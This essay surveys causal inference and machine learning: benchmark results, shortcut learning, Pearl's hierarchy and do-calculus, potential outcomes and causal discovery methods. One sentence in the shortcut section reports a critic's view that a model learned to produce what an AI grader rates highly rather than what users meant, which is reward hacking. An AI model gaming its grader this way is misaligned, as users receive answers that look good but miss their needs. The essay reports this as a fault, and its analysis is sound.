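Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argues for learning from the history of AI, in which researchers have repeatedly built their own knowledge into systems. This helps at first, but progress levels off, and eventually a more general method that can use more computing power overtakes the hand-built one. Sutton's examples are chess, Go, speech and vision, where the general methods that won were search and learning. Sutton argues that the contents of minds are endlessly complex, so researchers should build in only the methods for discovering them.

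Sutton's argument counts against causal knowledge that people write into a system by hand, but not against causal models that a system learns for itself. His examples also come from areas where data or practice games were plentiful. Computing power helps less where the data do not exist, as with a drug that nobody has taken. Even in vision, as Sutton acknowledges, successful networks had some assumptions built in, such as using the same feature detectors everywhere in an image.

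Results since 2019 have mostly supported Sutton's view. TheoPhysEval (2026) is a set of 50 unpublished research-level physics problems, each of which would typically take a world expert up to about a day. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 98% of the answers right at an average cost of under $3 per problem, according to the result quoted in Tabarrok's *Astra Held Its Ground (Truth)* (2026). It could search the literature and run programs, but it could not look up the solutions because the problems were unpublished.

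ARC-AGI-3 tests more directly how well a system copes with something new. It consists of small turn-based games with no instructions, so a player has to discover both the rules and the goal. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every game and leading AI models scored under 1%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September on the standard setup, where a model keeps only the notes it chooses to write. GPT-6.2 Astra reached 70.3% in November, according to Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

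GPT-6 Astra scored even higher, up to 99.9%, when it could keep its hidden reasoning from one move to the next. In one such run, it needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the older GPT-5.6 Sol tripled its score when it could retain its reasoning and condense long histories. Some of the early failures were therefore failures of memory. But better memory does not explain the rise from under 1% to 70.3%, because those scores were on the standard setup.

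Systems that rely only on symbolic search score far below contest winners on the earlier ARC-AGI-2 test. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) presents a program with no neural network that searches for short rules to explain each puzzle. It solved 13.33% of a public set of ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winner of the 2026 ARC-AGI-2 contest scored 91.25% on a private set, up from 24.03% for the previous year's winner. However, Case and Danger's program cost only $0.000035 per puzzle, and combining it with an earlier neural solver worked better than using either alone.

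These successes do not show that fitting patterns in passively recorded data is enough. OpenAI credits GPT-6 Astra's abilities to reinforcement learning as well as to pretraining on existing data. In the games, the model also acts and receives feedback. ARC Prize found that it wrote compact symbolic notes on the objects, the rules and its planned sequence of moves. When it could run code, it also wrote programs to simulate a game and check their predictions against what it observed. The agents in Frieder (2026), *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, similarly try short series of actions and keep files of confirmed rules and rejected hypotheses, without any training on the test games. They scored 75.56 on the contest's public leaderboard.

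So a system that learned from data now builds models of what its actions will do, and ARC Prize considers the system to have met the benchmark's requirement for "causal world models". Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, feels vindicated after years of arguing that AI needs symbolic world models, but says nobody knows how robust the system's ability to build them is. The games are deterministic and have fixed goals, so a wrong hypothesis is much easier to detect than it would be in medicine. Still, no programmer had to write the symbolic models, which fits Sutton's view that systems should make their own discoveries.

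### Can the data be broad enough?

Breiman's remedy for changed conditions was to collect new data. Much of the case for large-scale learning extends this idea. If the training data cover enough different conditions, few changes will take the model outside them. For example, a model might be trained on records from a thousand hospitals, some of which treat everyone, some nobody, and the rest only certain patients. If the model knows each hospital's policy, it could learn without a causal graph that 70% of patients recover where everyone receives treatment.

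The statistician Ying Nian Wu defended a similar view in an exchange that Pearl published. Wu argued that all models predict future observations and that the line between interpolating and extrapolating is relative, because a model that covers a vast range will rarely have to go beyond it. Pearl replied that, according to the ladder of causation, questions about policies still need experimental data or assumptions about such data. The data from the thousand hospitals may be confounded, for example, if those that treat everyone also have younger patients or better nurses. Interpreting the variation in such broad data therefore requires a causal assumption.

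Even when nobody plans to intervene, a model may rely on an association that does not last. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define a shortcut as a rule that works on test cases from the training distribution but fails when conditions change. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network learned the positions instead of the shapes, so it did no better than guessing once the objects moved. An ordinary test set could not have revealed this, because its stars and moons were in the same corners as in training.

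The same thing happens with real data. Besides failing to recognize cows on beaches, networks have labeled empty green hills as containing grazing sheep. One network trained to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays learned to identify which hospital a scan came from, partly from a metal token in the image. Because pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than at others, the network could predict it fairly well this way, but not on scans from new hospitals.

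The usual reply is that larger and more varied data sets remove shortcuts. They can help when the data include exceptions to the shortcut. If 1% of cow photographs show no grass, a collection of 10,000 has 100 exceptions and a collection of 10 million has 100,000. The grass rule is still 99% accurate, but a large network can reduce its error further by learning what cows look like. If the sources contain no exceptions, more photographs from them will not help, and someone has to find different sources.

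A network can also keep using a shortcut because it is useful. When an X-ray is ambiguous, knowing how common pneumonia is at the hospital improves the guess. The most accurate predictor for the original hospitals would therefore use the token even with unlimited data. Training on many more hospitals could teach a network to rely on the scan when it doesn't recognise the hospital. Other methods look for predictors that stay accurate across several known settings.

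Geirhos and colleagues rejected the hope that size alone would be enough, and recent evidence supports them. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) examines habits that language models pick up from accidental patterns in the examples developers use to shape their responses. The Tülu 3 models, which have 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, were trained on the same set of these examples. All three learned to give short answers in Malay and Indonesian, and to leave out their usual opening line when a request contained the words "Write a Python function". The smallest model followed such patterns most consistently, but the largest still followed them to a significant degree. This is good evidence that making a model bigger does not remove a shortcut when the data stay the same, though the comparison does not test whether more varied data would remove it.

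*Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) reports that some language models associate certain sentence structures with certain subjects, and do worse when a structure appears with a different subject. The study did not cover models that reason step by step, and it describes its results for GPT-4o and Llama 4 as speculative because outsiders cannot confirm what those models were trained on.

In vision, *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) repeats the cow test in reverse, with images that show an object's usual surroundings but not the object. A small open model, LLaVA-1.6-7B, reported the missing object in 56–65% of them. Further training to correct this error cut the rate to 12–23%. The model was old by 2026, so the result is weak evidence about the best current models.

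Richer training signals also seem to help. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) uses Waterbirds, a data set in which the type of bird usually matches the background. Conventionally trained networks relied on the background, while networks that also learned from language focused more on the bird. *MVI-Bench* (2025), a test of misleading images, likewise concludes that shortcuts are hard to remove when training supplies only the right answers, without reasons.

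Reinforcement learning creates another opportunity for shortcuts, because a model can learn what earns a high mark instead of what the user wants. Mowshowitz describes GPT-6.2 Astra as very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, but often poor at working out what the user meant. Training on a wider range of tasks would not fix this if the same grader marked all of them, because it would have the same blind spots on each.

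## The case for models of causes and interventions

Broader data can remove some shortcuts, but Pearl holds that there are questions no amount of passively recorded data can answer. Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, argues roughly as follows:

1. Human-level intelligence requires answers to questions about interventions ("What if we ban cigarettes?") and counterfactuals ("What if I had not smoked for the past two years?").
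2. Associations alone do not determine those answers.
3. Learning machines work almost entirely with associations, because they adjust their parameters to fit a stream of observations.
4. They therefore cannot answer such questions unless they also have a causal model.

To support the first premise, Pearl points to planning and the law. Planning means comparing the results of actions nobody has taken yet. A civil court uses a counterfactual when it holds a defendant responsible because the injury would probably not have happened without the defendant's conduct.

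Pearl asks what would happen if a shop doubled its price. The shop's records may include earlier price rises, but the shop had reasons for those, such as strong demand. Customers may react differently to a rise when demand isn't strong.

The third premise is the most open to challenge. Pearl maintains that a system that optimises some property of the observed data stays at the level of association, however sophisticated that property is. This is right for a system that only observes. But a reinforcement learner acts and observes the results, and Bareinboim and colleagues place reinforcement learning at the level of intervention. Language models are also hard to classify, because the text they learn from includes reports of experiments.

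### Identical data, opposite effects

Bareinboim, Correa, Ibeling and Icard turned the second premise into a theorem. An example from their chapter helps explain it. A drug looks helpful in the records because doctors give it mostly to people with a natural resistance to the disease. In their model, a quarter of the population is resistant. With the drug, all resistant people survive and everyone else dies. Without it, 70% of resistant people and 30% of the others survive. So only 25% would survive if everyone took the drug, compared with 0.25 × 0.7 + 0.75 × 0.3 = 40% if nobody did.

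Now imagine a different world, where 29% of patients take the drug purely by chance and it raises the probability of survival from 0.32 to 0.74. The records of who took the drug and who survived would look exactly the same:

| | Doctors select resistant patients | Chance decides who takes the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Share who take the drug | 29% | 29% |
| Survival among those who take it | 74% | 74% |
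| Survival among the others | 32% | 32% |
| Survival if everyone took it | 25% | 74% |
| Survival if nobody took it | 40% | 32% |

The drug is harmful in one world and beneficial in the other. A billion more records of the same two variables would not help tell the worlds apart, because any statistic calculated from those records would be the same in both.

Recording more variables does not solve the problem either. Suppose X, Z and Y are three switches, and each is on half the time. In one model, Z copies X and Y copies Z, each with a 10% error rate. In the other, Z copies Y and X copies Z, with the same error rates. Both models produce the same joint distribution of the three switches. But if someone turns X on, Y will be on with probability 0.82 in the first model and 0.5 in the second.

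One variable can affect another even when the two are not associated in the data. Bareinboim and colleagues describe a treatment that would save a quarter of all patients, but under current practice none of those patients ever receive it. In the records, treatment and recovery are independent, and half the patients recover. If everyone received the treatment, three quarters would recover.

### The Causal Hierarchy Theorem

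The Causal Hierarchy Theorem generalises these examples. For almost every SCM, the level of intervention does not "collapse" into the level of association, which means that another SCM can match it on every association but differ on the effect of some intervention. Passive data alone, however much there is, is therefore not enough to work out the effect of every action. The level of counterfactuals likewise does not collapse into the level of intervention, because another SCM can match the first on every intervention but differ on some counterfactual.

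"Almost every" here means that the SCMs for which a collapse happens take up zero volume in a many-dimensional space of SCMs, just as a line takes up zero area in a square. If there are finitely many variables, each with finitely many values, each point in this space is the list of probabilities that an SCM gives to all counterfactual statements. An SCM picked at random from any smooth distribution over the space has probability 0 of being one for which a collapse happens.

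All the exceptions concern counterfactuals. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) also proves that passive data are never enough to answer every question about interventions. One exception is a lamp that comes on if and only if its switch is on. This mechanism has no noise, so anyone who has tried the switch both ways also knows what would have happened last night if the switch had been off. Real systems like this exist, so "zero volume" does not mean "never found in practice".

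Where there is noise, experiments leave counterfactuals open, as with the hospital trial that could not show whether the treatment harmed anyone.

A failure to collapse means only that some question at the higher level stays open. Others may have an exact or approximate answer. In the drug example, 21.5% of all patients took the drug and survived, and 7.5% took it and died. These people would fare the same if everyone took it, so the records limit survival under that policy to between 21.5% and 92.5%, which is still a very wide range.

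The theorem limits what any learner can learn from a given kind of data, so it applies equally to a neural network and a human statistician. Either could learn a drug's average effect from a randomised trial. An AI system that experiments in a game and builds a correct model of it therefore does not contradict the theorem.

A system can also learn about interventions from passive data, given suitable assumptions. Bareinboim and colleagues stress that the theorem is not a general impossibility result, and cite the philosopher Nancy Cartwright's motto "no causes in, no causes out". Bareinboim (2025) describes an inference engine that takes a causal question, data, and a model containing the assumptions, and works out whether the data and assumptions together determine the answer. This qualifies Sutton's argument that general methods win as computing power grows, because more computing cannot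 replace the missing input, although a machine might obtain it by experimenting.

### Mechanisms that change one at a time

Schölkopf has a separate argument for causal models, about which parts of a model remain usable when conditions change. It would matter even to someone who never planned to intervene.

Schölkopf and von Kügelgen consider weather stations in Austria and Switzerland, with the altitude A and average temperature T of each. There are two ways to split the joint distribution into factors:

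P(A, T) = P(A) P(T | A) = P(T) P(A | T)

Both are correct, and for prediction within one country it makes no difference which one a learner uses. But altitude affects temperature, while temperature does not affect altitude. Here are some invented figures for two countries with the same physics and a different mix of stations:

| | Austria | Switzerland |
|---|---|---|
| Stations that are high up | 30% | 60% |
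| High stations that are cold | 90% | 90% |
| Low stations that are cold | 20% | 20% |
| All stations that are cold | 41% | 62% |
| Cold stations that are high up | 66% | 87% |

The first three rows belong to the causal factorisation, P(A) P(T | A). Only the mix of altitudes differs between the countries, so a model trained in Austria needs one new number to work in Switzerland. The last two rows come from the other factorisation, P(T) P(A | T), and both change. Someone who learned to guess altitude from temperature in Austria would have to relearn the relationship for Switzerland.

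This works because the process that makes high places cold does not depend on where people built weather stations. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen generalise this into the principle of independent causal mechanisms. Under this principle, changing one of the mechanisms that produce a system's variables does not change the others, and knowing some of the mechanisms gives no information about the rest. The variables can still be strongly dependent, as altitude and temperature are.

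According to the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis, a small change in a distribution usually comes from a change in one or a few mechanisms, so it affects only a few factors of the causal factorisation. In a non-causal factorisation, the same change tends to affect many factors at once. If the hypothesis is right, a system that has learned the causal factors can adapt to new conditions with less data, because it has less to relearn.

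The principle implies that whether unlabelled data can improve a predictor depends on the direction of cause and effect. People often try adding inputs without labels because labelled examples are scarce. If the input causes the label, the distribution of inputs should contain no information about the mechanism that turns inputs into labels, so the extra data should be useless. If the label causes the input, as a disease causes symptoms, the extra data may help. According to Schölkopf and von Kügelgen, a meta-analysis of published benchmark studies corroborated this. The result is encouraging because nobody had designed those benchmarks to test ideas about causes.

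Still, the principle is an assumption about the world, and people often violate it. If a drug becomes less effective because bacteria grow resistant to it, doctors will hear about this and prescribe it less. The mechanism for recovery and the mechanism for treatment then change together. Adding a variable for what doctors believe about the drug could restore independence, but the modeler has to think to include it. Whether a change is small or sparse also depends on the choice of variables. Dimming the lights in a room is one change in a model with a variable for brightness, but it alters every pixel in a photograph.

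### How a graph turns doing into seeing

If the graph is known and there are no hidden confounders, an intervention on X removes the factor for X from the joint distribution. In the hospital example, treating everybody removes P(T | S), and the remaining factors give the adjustment formula. These factors all describe the hospital's existing records, so the hospital can use those records to estimate the effect of treating everybody.

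With hidden confounders, this works only in some cases. In the drug example, the resistance is hidden but affects doctors' decisions only through the visible symptom, so adjusting for the symptom gives the correct 25% and 40%. If nobody had recorded the symptom, these figures could not be calculated from the data. Bareinboim and colleagues give two models that produce the same data and have the same graph, in which X affects Y and a hidden variable affects both. Yet setting X to 1 makes Y equal 1 with probability 5/8 in one model and 1/4 in the other.

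Pearl's do-calculus is a set of three rules for finding a formula if one exists. Each rule depends on whether two variables are independent in an altered version of the graph, which one checks by looking at the paths between them. A set of variables blocks a path if the path passes through a member of the set in the middle of a chain (A → B → C) or a fork (A ← B → C). It also blocks a path on which two arrows meet (A → B ← C), as long as neither B nor any effect of B is in the set. Two variables are independent given the set if it blocks every path between them. The rules are:

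1. An observation can be ignored. P(y | do(x), z, w) = P(y | do(x), w) if Y and Z are independent given X and W after deleting the arrows into X.
2. An action can be treated as an observation. P(y | do(x), do(z), w) = P(y | do(x), z, w) if Y and Z are independent given X and W after deleting the arrows into X and the arrows out of Z.
3. An action can be ignored. P(y | do(x), do(z), w) = P(y | do(x), w) if Y and Z are independent given X and W after deleting the arrows into X, and then the arrows into any variable in Z that is not a direct or indirect cause of W.

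The aim is to apply these rules, together with ordinary probability, until no "do" remains.

### The front-door formula

Pearl's standard example assumes that smoking (X) causes lung disease (Y) only by depositing tar in the lungs (M), and that a hidden gene (U) makes people more likely both to smoke and to develop the disease. The graph is X → M → Y, with arrows from U to X and from U to Y. Nobody has measured the gene, so the derivation cannot adjust for it and uses tar instead.

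1. Ordinary probability gives P(y | do(x)) = Σₘ P(m | do(x)) P(y | do(x), m).
2. By rule 2, P(m | do(x)) = P(m | x). With the arrow out of X deleted, the only path from X to M is X ← U → Y ← M, which is blocked because two arrows meet at Y.
3. By rule 2 again, P(y | do(x), m) = P(y | do(x), do(m)). Deleting the arrows into X and out of M leaves no path between M and Y.
4. By rule 3, P(y | do(x), do(m)) = P(y | do(m)). If someone sets the amount of tar directly, smoking has no other way to affect the disease.
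5. The remaining non-causal route from tar to disease is M ← X ← U → Y, and adjusting for smoking blocks it. So P(y | do(m)) = Σₓ′ P(x′) P(y | m, x′).

Putting the pieces together gives the front-door formula:

P(y | do(x)) = Σₘ P(m | x) Σₓ′ P(x′) P(y | m, x′)

The gene does not appear in it. To see the formula at work, take a hypothetical population in which half the people smoke:

| | Have tar | Disease rate with tar | Disease rate without tar | Overall disease rate |
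|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smokers | 90% | 60% | 50% | 59% |
| Non-smokers | 10% | 30% | 20% | 21% |

If everyone had tar, the disease rate would be 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.45, and if nobody had it, 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.35. If everyone smoked, the rate would then be 0.9 × 0.45 + 0.1 × 0.35 = 0.44, and if nobody smoked, 0.1 × 0.45 + 0.9 × 0.35 = 0.36. Smoking therefore raises the risk by 8 percentage points in this example. The observed difference between smokers and non-smokers is 38 points, and the gene accounts for the other 30.

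The formula works only if the diagram is right to leave out certain arrows. If smoking also damaged the lungs in some way other than through tar, or if the gene affected how much tar the lungs retain, the formula would give a wrong answer and no one could detect the error from the table. The data must also include smokers without tar and non-smokers with it.

The steps are easy to check, but the derivation is far from obvious, as *Reconciling Causality and Statistics* (2020) acknowledges. Algorithms can now find such derivations. Pearl conjectured that the three rules would always suffice, and *Pearl's Calculus of Intervention Is Complete* (2012) proves that they do, given the graph and the full distribution of the observed variables, so if the rules cannot produce a formula in that case, none exists.

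This guarantee can fail when the data come from an arbitrary collection of data sets, each covering some of the variables. Kivva, Novik and Kiyavash (2026), in *On the Incompleteness of do-calculus for Universal Identifiability*, give an example with four observed variables, where separate data sets cover three of the possible pairs. Together with the graph, these data sets determine the joint distribution of a fourth pair, but no sequence of the rules derives it. The rules never give a wrong result, but when someone combines evidence from separate studies in this way, failing to derive an answer no longer proves that there isn't one.

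### Planets behind a telescope's errors

Astronomers have used a known causal structure to find planets. NASA's Kepler space telescope, launched in 2009, observed 150,000 stars for four years to detect planets passing in front of them. A passing planet makes its star look slightly dimmer, and the telescope's errors were often orders of magnitude larger than this dimming.

Schölkopf and colleagues noticed similar noise in the measurements of stars light years apart. The stars could not be influencing one another, so the noise had to come from the telescope, which confounded all the measurements. Their method, half-sibling regression, predicts one star's brightness from the measurements of many others and subtracts the prediction. The other stars' measurements carry information about the telescope but none about planets around the target star, so what remains should be the target's own signal.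 If the other stars appear to dim by 1% and the target by 1.01%, the extra 0.01% is the part of interest. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen state that the method recovers the signal up to a constant, provided that the telescope's error is added to the signal and can be predicted from the other stars.

In 2013 a technical failure left the spacecraft unable to point precisely, which increased the errors in its measurements. The group combined their method with a model of what a passing planet looks like and searched the new data. They found 36 candidate planets, and astronomers later validated 21 of them.

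This scientific success shows what causal knowledge can add to an ordinary regression. A learner trained only to predict accurately would use any input that helped, including inputs that contain the planet's signal, and subtracting its prediction would then remove that signal. People used causal reasoning to decide which inputs to leave out, because they already knew that distant stars do not affect one another. The case supports using causal models where the structure is known, but it is not evidence about whether a machine could have worked out that structure.

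### Potential outcomes and the dispute over graphs

Many statisticians and epidemiologists do causal inference without graphs. Jerzy Neyman proposed the potential-outcomes framework for randomised experiments, and Donald Rubin extended it to observational data. The effect of a treatment on patient i is Yᵢ(1) − Yᵢ(0), the difference between the patient's potential outcomes with and without the treatment. One of the two is always unobserved, so causal inference becomes a problem of missing data.

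Filling in the missing outcomes requires assumptions. One patient's treatment must not affect another's outcome, which fails for vaccines because they also protect people who have not had them. There must be only one version of each treatment. Among patients with the same recorded characteristics, who gets treated must be unrelated to the potential outcomes, a condition called conditional ignorability. In the hospital example, it holds if doctors' choices among equally ill patients are unrelated to how those patients would fare. The adjustment formula follows from these assumptions without the need for a graph.

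People in this tradition see several problems with graphs, including that they are unnecessary. *Causal inference: I recommend the classical approach* (2019), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, recommends understanding an observational study by comparing it to a hypothetical controlled experiment, which makes the researcher specify the treatment and who could have received it. Gelman also doubts that the do-operator makes sense as a general construct. In *"The Book of Why" by Pearl and Mackenzie* (2019), he adds that arrows are "if-then" statements, while statistics is mostly about "how much".

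The complaint about quantities is a weaker objection than it seems. Gelman partly acknowledges this by agreeing with Pearl that graphs and statistical estimation do different jobs. The doubt about the do-operator is a stronger objection for variables like obesity, where "setting" the variable could mean many things. But potential outcomes have the same difficulty, so that framework has to assume a single version of each treatment.

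Defenders of graphs reply, with good reason, that conditional ignorability is hard to judge directly for a given list of characteristics because it concerns outcomes that nobody observes. With a graph, one can check it by tracing paths. People who skip this step sometimes adjust for everything they have measured, and this can go wrong. In Schölkopf and von Kügelgen's example with three covariates, adjusting for the first, the second or both gives the right answer, but adding the third, which the treatment affects, introduces bias. A commenter on the Gelman blog post insists that graphs are sometimes necessary because they convey information that other statistical methods cannot.

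The two approaches are mathematically close. The potential outcome Yᵢ(t) corresponds to the value of Y in an SCM after do(T = t), with the noise fixed at person i's values. Most researchers therefore treat the frameworks as interchangeable. De Lara (2023), in *A clarification on the links between potential outcomes and do-interventions*, warns that the two kinds of counterfactual do not automatically agree and works out the conditions under which they do. Some statisticians use both frameworks. Thomas Richardson and James Robins, who wrote the review with Wang, developed graphs whose nodes are potential outcomes.

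The choice between a hypothetical experiment and a graph depends largely on the problem. For one treatment and one outcome, a carefully described hypothetical experiment may be all a researcher needs. A graph is more useful when there are many variables and any of them might be a cause, which is the usual situation for an AI system. But a graph supports conclusions only because it leaves some arrows out, and in fields such as economics, where almost anything might affect anything else, it can be hard to justify leaving out any.

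## Can causal structure be recovered from data?

Background knowledge from an expert, or from a language model trained on human writing, can sometimes justify leaving an arrow out of a causal graph. For example, a treatment cannot affect a patient's age. When such knowledge is not enough, researchers use causal discovery, which infers the graph from data. Experiments are often slow, expensive or unethical, so many methods try to infer as much as possible from data collected without intervening. These methods need a table whose columns are already meaningful variables, such as severity and recovery, and finding those variables in raw data is a separate problem.

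### From independences to arrows

Two variables are conditionally independent given a third if, once you know the third, learning one of them doesn't help you predict the other. In the chain X → Y → Z, for example, X and Z are associated overall but not among cases with the same value of Y. If the graph is known, one can find such independences by tracing its paths, as in the do-calculus. Discovery methods instead find the independences in the data and then search for graphs that imply them.

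This works only if the data contain no independences other than those the graph implies, an assumption called faithfulness. Take Schölkopf and von Kügelgen's example of a failure:

X₂ := αX₁ + U₂, X₃ := βX₁ + X₂ + U₃

Substituting the first equation into the second gives X₃ = (α + β)X₁ + U₂ + U₃. If β = −α, the direct effect of X₁ on X₃ cancels the effect through X₂, so X₁ and X₃ are independent even though X₁ is a cause of X₃. Exact cancellation would be a strange coincidence if the coefficients were unrelated, but a thermostat is designed to produce something close to it. Cold weather cools a house and also makes the heating run harder, so the indoor temperature may hardly vary with the weather.

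A staircase lamp with two switches violates faithfulness in another way. Flipping either switch turns the lamp on or off. But if each switch is up half the time, independently of the other, knowing the position of only one switch doesn't help you predict whether the lamp is on.

### The PC algorithm by hand

The PC algorithm, named after Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour, is a standard way of getting from independences to a graph. Suppose a garage has checked 1,000 cars:

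| | Fails to start | Starts |
|---|---|---|
| Flat battery, empty tank | 20 | 0 |
| Flat battery, fuel in tank | 180 | 0 |
| Good battery, empty tank | 80 | 0 |
| Good battery, fuel in tank | 0 | 720 |

The algorithm gets these counts but no information about which variables are causes.

1. Connect every pair of variables with a line that has no arrowhead.
2. Remove the line between any two variables that are independent. Of the 100 cars with an empty tank, 20 have a flat battery, and so do 180 of the 900 with fuel. Both shares are 20%, so the line between battery and tank goes. The other two lines stay, because cars with a flat battery or an empty tank fail to start more often than the rest.
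3. Test the remaining lines again while holding a neighbouring variable fixed. Among cars with fuel, all those with a flat battery fail and all those with a good battery start, so the line between battery and starting stays. Among cars with a good battery, the same comparison keeps the line between tank and starting.
4. Look for colliders, where two arrows meet. Battery and tank are both connected to starting but not to each other. If starting were the middle of a chain or a fork, battery and tank would be associated in the full records. They are not, so both arrows must point at starting.

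The result is battery → starting ← tank. In larger graphs, step 3 continues with two variables held fixed, then three, and so on.

Once PC has found a collider, it can sometimes orient other lines. Suppose the garage also records whether each driver was late for work, which depends partly on whether the car started. An arrow from lateness to starting would create another collider and make battery and lateness independent. But drivers with flat batteries are late more often, so the arrow must run from starting to lateness. PC can infer this direction without data on which event came first.

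### Why a chain and a fork look the same

If the true graph is X → Y → Z, PC learns much less. The line between X and Z survives step 2 but disappears in step 3, because X and Z are independent given Y. This rules out a collider at Y but leaves three graphs: X → Y → Z, X ← Y ← Z and X ← Y → Z. A line of algebra shows why data cannot separate the chain from the fork:

P(x) P(y | x) P(z | y) = P(x, y) P(z | y) = P(y) P(x | y) P(z | y)

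The left-hand side is the factorisation for the chain X → Y → Z, and the right-hand side is the one for the fork. Both graphs can produce exactly the same distributions. Graphs that imply the same independences are called Markov equivalent. Two graphs are equivalent exactly when they have the same lines and the same colliders, counting only colliders whose two causes have no arrow between them. PC returns the whole class of equivalent graphs and leaves a line undirected where its direction differs between them.

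PC also assumes that there are no hidden confounders. The garage's pattern of independences could arise if one hidden factor affected both battery and starting, and another affected both tank and starting. The FCI algorithm allows for hidden confounders, but its conclusions are weaker. From the garage's records, it could establish only that failing to start does not cause a flat battery or an empty tank.

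Conditional independence is notoriously hard to test with real samples when the variables are continuous and several must be held fixed. A wrong result can also lead to more errors, because later steps rely on which lines earlier ones removed.

### Scoring whole graphs

Another family of methods gives each candidate graph a score and looks for the highest. A common choice is the Bayesian information criterion (BIC):

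score(G) = log p(data | G, best-fitting parameters) − (k/2) log m

Here k is the number of parameters and m is the number of cases. Adding an arrow never makes the best fit worse, so without the second term the densest graphs would always score highest. With 1,000 cases, each extra parameter has to raise the log-likelihood by about 3.5 to offset its penalty.

The main obstacle is the number of possible graphs. There are 29,281 directed graphs without loops on 5 variables and about 4.18 quintillion on 10. A computer that scored a billion graphs per second would need about 132 years to score all the graphs on 10 variables. Practical methods therefore search greedily, making whichever small change improves the score most, and they can get stuck on a graph that isn't the best. Even a complete search would not distinguish a chain from a fork, because both fit the data equally well with the same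 number of parameters.

### Direction from the noise

With only two variables, there is no third variable to condition on, so independence tests cannot tell X → Y from Y → X. Assuming a particular form for the mechanism sometimes makes it possible to distinguish them. One such assumption is the additive noise model, Y := f(X) + V, where the noise V is independent of X.

For example, someone rolls a die and calls the result X. They then toss a coin, add 1 if it lands heads, and call the total Y. Whatever X is, Y − X is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so an additive noise model fits from X to Y. In the other direction, if Y is 4, X is equally likely to be 3 or 4. But if Y is 1, X must be 1, and if Y is 7, X must be 6. The uncertainty about X depends on Y, so no additive noise model fits from Y to X. A program given only the pairs of numbers can therefore infer that X is the cause, provided it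 assumes that one variable causes the other with additive noise.

This asymmetry holds for most functions and noise distributions. The most important exception is a linear function with Gaussian (bell-curve) noise and a Gaussian cause. The data then form a tilted ellipse, and an additive model fits equally well in both directions. This is awkward because people often try linear models with Gaussian noise first.

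The assumption of independent noise can also be false. For example, spending varies more among rich households than among poor ones, so the noise in spending is not independent of income. An additive model may then fit in neither direction, or fit better in the wrong one. A hidden confounder can also mislead the basic method, although some extensions allow for one. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen say only that a range of methods can now detect causal direction "better than chance".

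### How simulated data gave the answer away

In 2018, a method called NOTEARS seemed to offer a way to avoid searching through the enormous number of possible graphs. It gives every possible arrow a numerical weight and adjusts all the weights together in small steps, much as one trains a neural network. It minimizes the squared error in predicting each variable from the others, while requiring that a smooth formula equal zero, which happens only if the graph has no loops. On simulated data, NOTEARS recovered graphs very close to the true ones, and many researchers extended it.

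Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald (2021), in *Beware of the Simulated DAG!*, found that much of this success probably came from the way people simulate data. Their explanation starts with two variables, B := wA + noise. The squared error for the graph A → B is the variance of A, which has no cause to predict it, plus the part of B's variance that A cannot predict. Suppose w = 1 and both A and the noise in B have variance 1, so that B has variance 2. Now measure A in millimetres instead of centimetres:

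| | A in centimetres | A in millimetres |
|---|---|---|
| Error of A → B | 1 + 1 = 2 | 100 + 1 = 101 |
| Error of B → A | 2 + 0.5 = 2.5 | 2 + 50 = 52 |
| Graph with the smaller error | A → B | B → A |

With two variables, the method draws the arrow from the one with less variance to the one with more, so changing the units can reverse the arrow even though the causal relationship is the same.

In typical simulations, variance tends to increase from causes to effects. Researchers draw the coefficients at random, often with absolute values between 0.5 and 2, so most of them amplify the cause. Each variable also accumulates variance from everything upstream of it. Reisach and colleagues defined *varsortability* as the share of directed paths that run from a variable with less variance to one with more. It averaged above 0.94 in their simulated graphs, compared with 0.5 expected by chance.

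They then wrote a deliberately simple program that sorts the variables by variance and regresses each one on those before it. It matched NOTEARS. When they rescaled every variable to have variance 1, NOTEARS did far worse. On a real data set of protein measurements, varsortability was only 0.57, and neither NOTEARS nor the simple program was consistently better.

Even after the data are rescaled, a program can guess the causal direction in a simulated chain better than chance, because the correlation between neighbouring variables tends to grow along the causal order. This finding does not affect PC, which does not depend on the scale of the data. But a high score on randomly generated graphs may reflect patterns in the simulations that do not occur in real data.

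### What experiments add

Experiments can separate graphs that are Markov equivalent. For the three graphs that PC could not distinguish, it is enough to set Y:

| True graph | What changes when someone sets Y |
|---|---|
| X → Y → Z | Z |
| X ← Y ← Z | X |
| X ← Y → Z | X and Z |

Setting X would be less useful. It would change Y and Z if the graph were X → Y → Z, but it would change neither in the other two graphs, so it couldn't distinguish between those two.

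*Active Causal Experimentalist (ACE)* (Cooper and Velasquez, 2026) cites earlier results that n − 1 experiments are enough to recover the causal structure of n variables, and that sometimes all of them are necessary. Choosing each experiment based on the results of previous ones reduces the number needed. Bayesian methods do this by keeping a probability for each possible graph and picking the experiment expected to reduce the uncertainty most. This takes a lot of computation because there are so many graphs, and the largest evaluation of one leading method covered a network of 20 genes. Cooper and Velasquez trained a small language model to choose experiments in a simulated system of 30 variables. Its choices led to an error of 1.95, compared with 5.80 for random choices. However, their method takes the graph as given and estimates only the mechanisms.

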